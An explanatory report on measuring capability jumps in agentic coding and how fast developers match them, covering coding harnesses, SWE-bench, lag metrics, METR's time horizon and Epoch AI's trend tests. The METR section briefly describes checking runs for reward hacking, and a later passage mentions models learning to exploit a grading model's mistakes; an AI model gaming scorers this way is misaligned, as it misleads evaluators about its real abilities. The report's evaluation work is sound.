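# Capability jumps in agentic coding and how fast other developers match them

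## Agentic coding, capability jumps and how a lag between developers is measured

Agentic coding is software work in which an AI model plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and corrects itself over many steps. Before it became common, programmers mostly asked language models for individual functions, then copied the code into their projects and tested it themselves. The best-known coding agents are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which went on general release in May 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the arrival of working agents as a step increase in the usefulness of models. They treat Claude Opus 4.5 as the start of the agentic period and report that a downloadable Chinese model overtook it in less than five months.

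A statement like that combines the size of a jump with the length of a lag. Either figure can change a good deal with the method of measurement, partly because of what an agent consists of.

### From issue to passing tests

In an invented example, a calendar library has a function that adds years to a date. A user reports on the project's public page that adding one year to 29 February 2024 crashes the program, because 2025 has no 29 February. A maintainer gives this report, called an issue, to a coding agent.

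The agent consists of a model and a harness, sometimes called a scaffold, which is the program that gives the model tools and files and runs it in a loop. The harness first sends the model the text of the issue and a list of tools for searching, opening and changing files and for running commands. A language model can only produce text, so its reply is a written request to search for the function's name. The harness runs the search and returns the result. The model then requests the file containing the function and, once the harness returns it, writes a four-line script that repeats the user's steps. The harness runs the script, which crashes as the user described.

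The model edits the function to fall back to 28 February and outputs a request to run the project's tests. One test fails because a second function, which adds months, relied on the crash to detect impossible dates. The model revises its edit, adds a test for leap years and reruns all the tests, which now pass. It then writes a short summary instead of another request, which ends the loop, and the maintainer receives a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

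The model makes all the decisions in this sequence, including when to stop. The harness executes the commands, restricts what the model may touch and keeps the record of the session. The record matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session exceeds it. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced a compaction function that replaces older material with a summary as a session nears a set limit. 9to5Mac reported that Codex uses a different method for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next, because repeated summaries can lose the reason an earlier fix failed.

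Such details affect scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model scored 70.48% on a test of online research without the company's techniques for managing context, memory and subordinate agents, and 85.30% with them. After Anthropic made its test machines more reliable, the scores of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 rose above those their own developers had reported. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the two together completed computer-use tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure does not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

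A model with a lower score can also be the better product. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5, but they judge that Opus 4.5 gave users a better experience because Anthropic had put more work into its harness. They base this on their reading of expert opinion and report no measurement of it.

### Building and scoring a coding benchmark

Many of the best-known coding benchmarks follow the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which uses the records open-source projects keep of their fixes. A contributor proposes a fix as a "pull request", often with tests attached, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. A merged fix with tests therefore provides a real problem, a known solution and a way to check other solutions.

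The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the new tests on the code before and after the human fix. They kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the code installed and ran without errors. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

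For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the repair, but not the tests from the original pull request. After the model submits a patch, a script applies it and runs those hidden tests, along with older tests (a median of 51 per task) that check whether the rest of the program still works. A task counts as solved only if the patch applies and every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. Partial fixes get no credit, so the first edit in the calendar example, which fixed the leap-day crash but broke the function for months, would have scored zero.

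Finding the code to change is much of the work. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changed about 33. The models of 2023 could not search the codebase in a loop. A keyword program picked some files, and the model wrote its patch in one attempt. Claude 2, the best of the first models tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files the human had edited, and 5.9% when they also removed most of the irrelevant lines. Changing the text the model was given therefore tripled its score, even before modern harnesses existed.

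One weakness of the design is that each set of hidden tests comes from one person's solution. A test may require a detail that the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix can fail. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists over-specific tests, vague issue texts and awkward installation as the faults that led OpenAI and the SWE-bench team to produce SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version. Later variants, which *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys, add other programming languages, issues with images, and longer tasks such as those in SWE-bench Pro. Another weakness is contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. The issues and their fixes are public, so a model trained after a fix appeared may have seen it.

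Even on a sound test, a model's score depends on how much effort it is set to spend on a task, which developers now let users choose. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of its smaller predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at the highest effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores on a newer coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" effort and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Some of that eight-point gap may come from the difference in effort, but how much is unknown.

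### Level, slope and months of progress

A capability jump is a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted for the same date. For example, if the frontier (the best score of any released model) has been rising by 3 points a month on a 100-point test, the trend might predict a score of 60 for 1 March. A model released that day with a score of 72 would be 12 points above the trend. That equals four months of progress at the earlier rate, so the trend would not have reached 72 until 1 July.

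On the day of release, the data fit three kinds of jump equally well, and only results from later models can distinguish them. If the frontier keeps rising by 3 points a month, the jump was a one-off rise in level, and the frontier stays four months ahead of the old trend permanently. If it now rises by 4.5 points a month, the slope has changed, and by 1 July the lead over the old trend has grown to 18 points, or six months. If nothing better appears until July, the old trend catches up, and the jump only delivered the expected progress early.

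Some measures grow by doubling instead of by a steady number of points. One is the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For these measures, the months gained equal the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the observed value divided by the predicted value. With a doubling time of four months, a model at three times the predicted value is about 6.3 months ahead of trend.

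The conversion into months depends on an accurate trend, because a steeper trend makes the same surplus worth fewer months. Percentage scores also have a ceiling, so measured progress on an ageing test flattens even if models keep improving. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that no single line can cover the history, and they divide it into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, agentic), each with its own tests. That avoids the ceiling, but anyone who divides the series at the supposed jumps has assumed them before measuring. The start of the agentic era is hard to see on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* ranks that model second among the 148 tracked at the time of release, so the model did not advance the frontier on this index.

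### Calendar lag, catch-up time and score gap

There are at least three ways to measure the distance between developers. The score gap is the difference in points between two models on one test or index. Calendar lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today. The economist Li Gan sets out these distinctions in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of what would happen if a leading country paused its AI development.

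An invented example shows how far the score gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time can diverge. A leader scores 72 on a 100-point test and a follower scores 60, and both improve by 3 points a month. The score gap is 12 points, which sounds close because the follower solves five tasks for every six the leader solves. The calendar lag is four months, because the leader passed 60 four months ago. The catch-up time depends on where the follower's progress comes from. If 0.6 points a month come from its own research, the other 2.4 come from diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to others, which closes a fifth of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops improving, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, so the follower's progress slows.

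In Gan's formula the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a the monthly gain from the follower's own research. Here that gives 5 × ln 5, or about eight months, twice the calendar lag. With no diffusion and 3 points a month of its own, the follower would need exactly four.

Gan's main scenario has a follower six months behind that needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, which implies that about four fifths of its progress comes from diffusion. Both time figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With as much computing power as the leader, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is less than its lag, because its own research would be fast and speeding up. Catch-up time is thus the most informative of the three measures about a pause, but also the hardest to check, because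 it describes an event that has not happened. Cloutier and colleagues use the term differently when they write that an open model caught up with Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They mean the time from the release of Opus 4.5 to the release of an open model that beat it, while the leaders kept advancing.

Near a jump, a small difference in score can make a large difference in calendar lag. For example, the frontier might reach 60 on 1 March and stay there until it jumps to 72 on 1 July. A follower that scores 60 on 2 July is then four months behind, while one that scores 61 that day is one day behind, because no model had reached 61 before 1 July.

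The choice of dates also affects the measured lag. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters (the numbers fixed in training) and run or modify it. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still in effect closed. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that day that it was available through Moonshot's service and that the company had promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) later reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

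In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights came out. The closed model was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, and the lag was 64 days. Measured to the open model's October launch, it would have been 52 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed, and the newer Fable 5.2 led the open model by 31 points (368 against 337) on the index Raschka used. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make every such lag longer.

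### The releases and their dates

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | closed |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | closed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | closed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | closed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | early April 2026, restricted | closed |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | about April 2026 | open |
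| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | closed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | closed |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | about June 2026 | open |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | open |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026, selected customers first | closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026; weights 4 November | open |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | closed |
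| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | closed |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | weights 1 December 2026 | open |

Developers' own announcements and release notes date six of these releases. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) covers Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) cover the other two. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from Brave New Coin, the date for GPT-6 Astra from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the date for GPT-6.2 Astra from Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). Raschka gives the dates on which the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo appeared. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) places Kimi K3 in July. The months for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 are estimates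 from intervals that Cloutier and colleagues report, which put Kimi K2.6 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2.

The length of a lag depends on which event counts as the release. Mythos Preview had only a strictly limited distribution, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A lag counted from that preview is longer than one counted from Fable 5, its successor for general use. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch, and restored it on 1 July. Raschka puts Amazon Ergo 175 days behind Fable 5 on the day Ergo's weights came out. The lag is 153 days if it is counted from the date Anthropic restored access.

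## METR's time horizon: the length of software task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation, states its 50% time horizon in human working time, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less.

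METR can keep adding longer tasks, so its scale has no fixed ceiling, whereas percentage scores flatten as they near 100%. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart but cites the AI Futures Project's view that METR's measure is "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

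### Timing people and running models

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check its result. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a task lasting many hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

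METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it records four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project.

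METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a harness. It starts six independent runs of each task in the main set, and the agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to check the records for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Several reviewers examine the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

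### The curve and the 50% and 80% readings

The passes and fails of one model form a cloud of points, mostly passes among the short tasks and fails among the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve through them, an S-shaped line that falls from certain success to certain failure as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR gives less weight in the fit to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates.

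METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Together, these figures imply a success curve with a slope of about 0.58, meaning each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance on a one-hour task and 40% on a task of 9 hours 38 minutes. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would have been 72 minutes. Users can therefore learn little from the 50% horizon alone about how reliably the model finishes half-hour tasks.

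The percentages describe success across a group of tasks, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates the confidence interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

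### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

| Model | METR's estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | about 6.6 h | 3 h 20 min to 17 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 14.5 h (11 h 59 min after correction) | 6 h to 98 h (before correction) |
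| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h |

The intervals are widest for the best models because the suite has few tasks that they fail. METR attributed the 20-hour upper limit for Opus 4.5 to that shortage and did not expect further testing to confirm it. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

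METR corrected Opus 4.6's horizon because of a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Until 3 March 2026, its program penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of a very strong model's data comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those points falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

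When METR tested Mythos Preview, the task suite had few tasks long enough to measure the model's time horizon. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's estimate for the model starts at 16 hours, and METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### A doubling time of seven months, then 3.6

In its first paper, published in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time Horizon 1.1 left that figure almost unchanged, at 196 days. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 with the old ones. For models since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109.

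Both suites therefore show faster growth in recent years, but some of the speed in the January figures comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepens the trend between them. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Epoch AI, whose curve fitting is covered in the next section, also found acceleration in measures of programming and mathematics.

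The time horizon calculation needed more long tasks, because most of the original ones had taken people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update of 20 November 2026, which adds much longer tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

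That is about 110 days, half the original figure. It is no faster than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024, although the two numbers are based on different tasks and are not strictly comparable. The evidence supports growth well above the 2019 to 2025 rate but does not show a further acceleration during 2026.

The November update also includes open-ended work, where the results are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

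A likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to problems with a clear test of success, and nobody has a comparable number for problems without one.

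### What critics dispute and how METR answers

Much of the argument about precision concerns the human times. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. In an analysis from March 2026, METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

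Other corrections lengthen the horizon instead. METR leaves out people who fail when it estimates how long a task takes, although someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted the failures and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. In a list of the method's limits written for METR, one of the original paper's main authors explains that failures were left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

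The shape of the curve can also distort the estimate. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened the curve, which raised the predicted success on very long tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other curves that METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%.

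METR responds that reasonable alternatives mostly give estimates inside its published intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the statistics. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it also implies that the central figures, which most people quote, deserve little trust on their own.

Another complaint is that the tasks are too clean, whereas real work involves colleagues, unstated requirements and code the worker has known for years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. METR had not measured all the models, so the ratios rely on a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities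 Index, which may account for part of the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) needed no such conversion because it tested six models directly on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

METR largely agrees with this criticism. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and its original paper found that agents did worse on messier ones. Later it found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The software horizon also does not apply to other fields. For computer tasks that depend on reading a screen, METR measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The critics have shown that a 27-hour horizon does not mean a company can hand a model a 27-hour job, but they have not shown that the horizon ranks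 models wrongly or that its growth is an illusion. A model can improve rapidly on clean tasks and more slowly on messy ones.

Developers build harnesses around their own models, so the choice of harness could also distort the comparison. METR tried Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference from its usual harnesses. It had earlier moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to the open-source system Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3 fell from 94 to 78 and Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. Some of this is chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Such differences are small compared with a confidence interval that spans several hours, but they are a sizeable share of the gap between neighbouring models, such as Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes and GPT-5.2 at 6.6 hours.

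### A single release against the trend

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best test of whether the time horizon can reveal a capability jump. It came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon had followed the trend of doubling every 131 days, it would have reached about 7 hours 20 minutes by then. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 1.6 times as long and about three months ahead of the trend.

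If METR leaves out the 34 publicly available tasks and counts only the private ones, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on trend. The same change moves the horizons of most models by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop for Opus 4.6 comes from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another.

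Contamination could explain the scores, since the tasks and solutions are public. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR accepts the scores as real because Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation problems. The model probably did improve sharply in a narrow kind of work, and a handful of tasks were enough to produce a jump in its overall time horizon.

The intervals support the same conclusion. They have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or roughly four months of progress at recent rates. Developers now often release models closer together than that. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set helps them all. Even so, the METR author who listed the method's limits sees little point in asking whether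 a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A release that exceeded the trend by a factor of five or more would stand out, but none of the models in the table comes close.

METR itself relied on other evidence when it compared two recent releases. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement may be sound, but it does not measure how far the model was above trend.

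A jump can also appear on one measure but not another. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, recently departed from their earlier trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output.

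Patchy coverage also makes it harder to measure the lag between developers. METR does not test every important model, and after adding Mythos Preview it still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without an estimate. To test open-weight models, METR needs an outside provider that runs them correctly and does not store its private tasks. When a follower's model has no estimate, the lag can look longer than it was.

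The slope over several years is much more certain than any single model's horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon barely changes the slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, if METR has misjudged the length of long tasks in particular, the error affects only the newest models and could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

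Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, ran into this problem when she published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Within weeks she wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that her predictions for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. The table shows the time horizons that different trends would have implied for 20 November, starting from five hours on the day Opus 4.5 came out.

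| Basis of the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 84 hours |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 only | 58 days | 380 hours |

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours lies between the first two predictions. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the seven-month trend was evidently too slow, and Cotra had reason to expect more than it implied. By November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) was arguing for a much faster pace still, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Extrapolating from the rate between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, however, would have given a forecast 14 times too high, and the change of tasks probably doesn't explain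 an error that large.

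## Epoch AI's trend tests: a single jump or faster progress

A forecast based on the gain between two consecutive releases will be wrong if that gain was a one-off. Telling a one-off gain from a lasting change of pace requires several years of scores on one scale, and few benchmarks stay useful that long. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine short-lived benchmarks into one long series. Epoch then used the index to test whether progress had sped up, and METR later did the same with Anthropic's in-house version of the index.

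### How the ECI joins tests together

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, although most models have taken only some of them. The method comes from item response theory, the statistics with which examiners compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of who answered what correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as one question and predict a model's score on it:

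score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the discrimination sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the steepness depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, but only near that level. If their difficulty varies, the score rises more gradually over a wider range of ability.

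In an invented example, an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Model A scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88%, which the formula converts to an ability of 2. B also scores 27% on a hard test with the same discrimination. That score means B's ability is one unit below the test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its ability is 4. C is therefore 4 units ahead of A, although the two never took the same test.

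The result depends on the hard test's discrimination. If it is 2, the same scores imply a difficulty of 2.5 for the test and an ability of 3 for C. A second model's scores on both tests would show which discrimination is right.

Ho and colleagues fitted values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, choosing those that brought the predictions closest to 1,324 real scores. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

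A single index score also averages over different skills, so it understates a jump confined to coding. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored below prediction on GeoBench, which tests more than text. This averaging may be why Opus 4.5 looks unremarkable on the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives it 149.9 points, level with GPT-5 and four points below Gemini 3 Pro. That put it fifth at its release, though Epoch AI reported second place elsewhere. Less than half a point separates second place from fifth, so small changes in the data can reorder them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is six points wide, which is nearly five months of progress at the recent rate.

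### Eight curves, scored on later data

Epoch AI's first test compared a straight line with a line that bends once, using the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting bend fell on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio between the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1. However, Epoch AI required the two segments to meet at the bend, so a single jump could only appear as a steeper slope. It also left smooth acceleration out of the comparison.

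*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, filled both gaps. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, and the second was a line that could change slope once. The third was two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for the rest. Because these two lines need not meet, they can show a rise in level as well as a change in slope. The other five curved upwards smoothly, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

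A flexible curve can follow past data more closely than a simple one without forecasting better. Epoch AI therefore scored the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the test each time, until the data ran out. Epoch AI had chosen the six-month window in advance, and it also checked whether dropping a single data point would change which curve predicted best.

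On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allow acceleration. The pair of separate lines predicted best across those three. It had both a one-off jump for reasoning models in 2024 and a slope two to three times as steep afterward. Several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not commit to a growth rate. It also cannot say which change caused the break, because developers began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning in the same months. The break came more than a year before Opus 4.5, and Epoch AI did not test separately for another one in late 2025.

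WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. But the results cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the trend test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because computers can grade millions of attempts without human judgement. A research plan or a legal argument must be graded by a person, or by another model whose mistakes the trained model can learn to exploit. Benchmark designers also prefer problems that are easy to check, so their tests cover the work that training improves most. Epoch AI warns that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

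### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since looked for a more recent change of pace at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to run the models. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline.

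Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Progress on it since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

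Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. That reading no longer fits once METR adds unreleased internal models, because progress across the later models was faster than the earlier pace.

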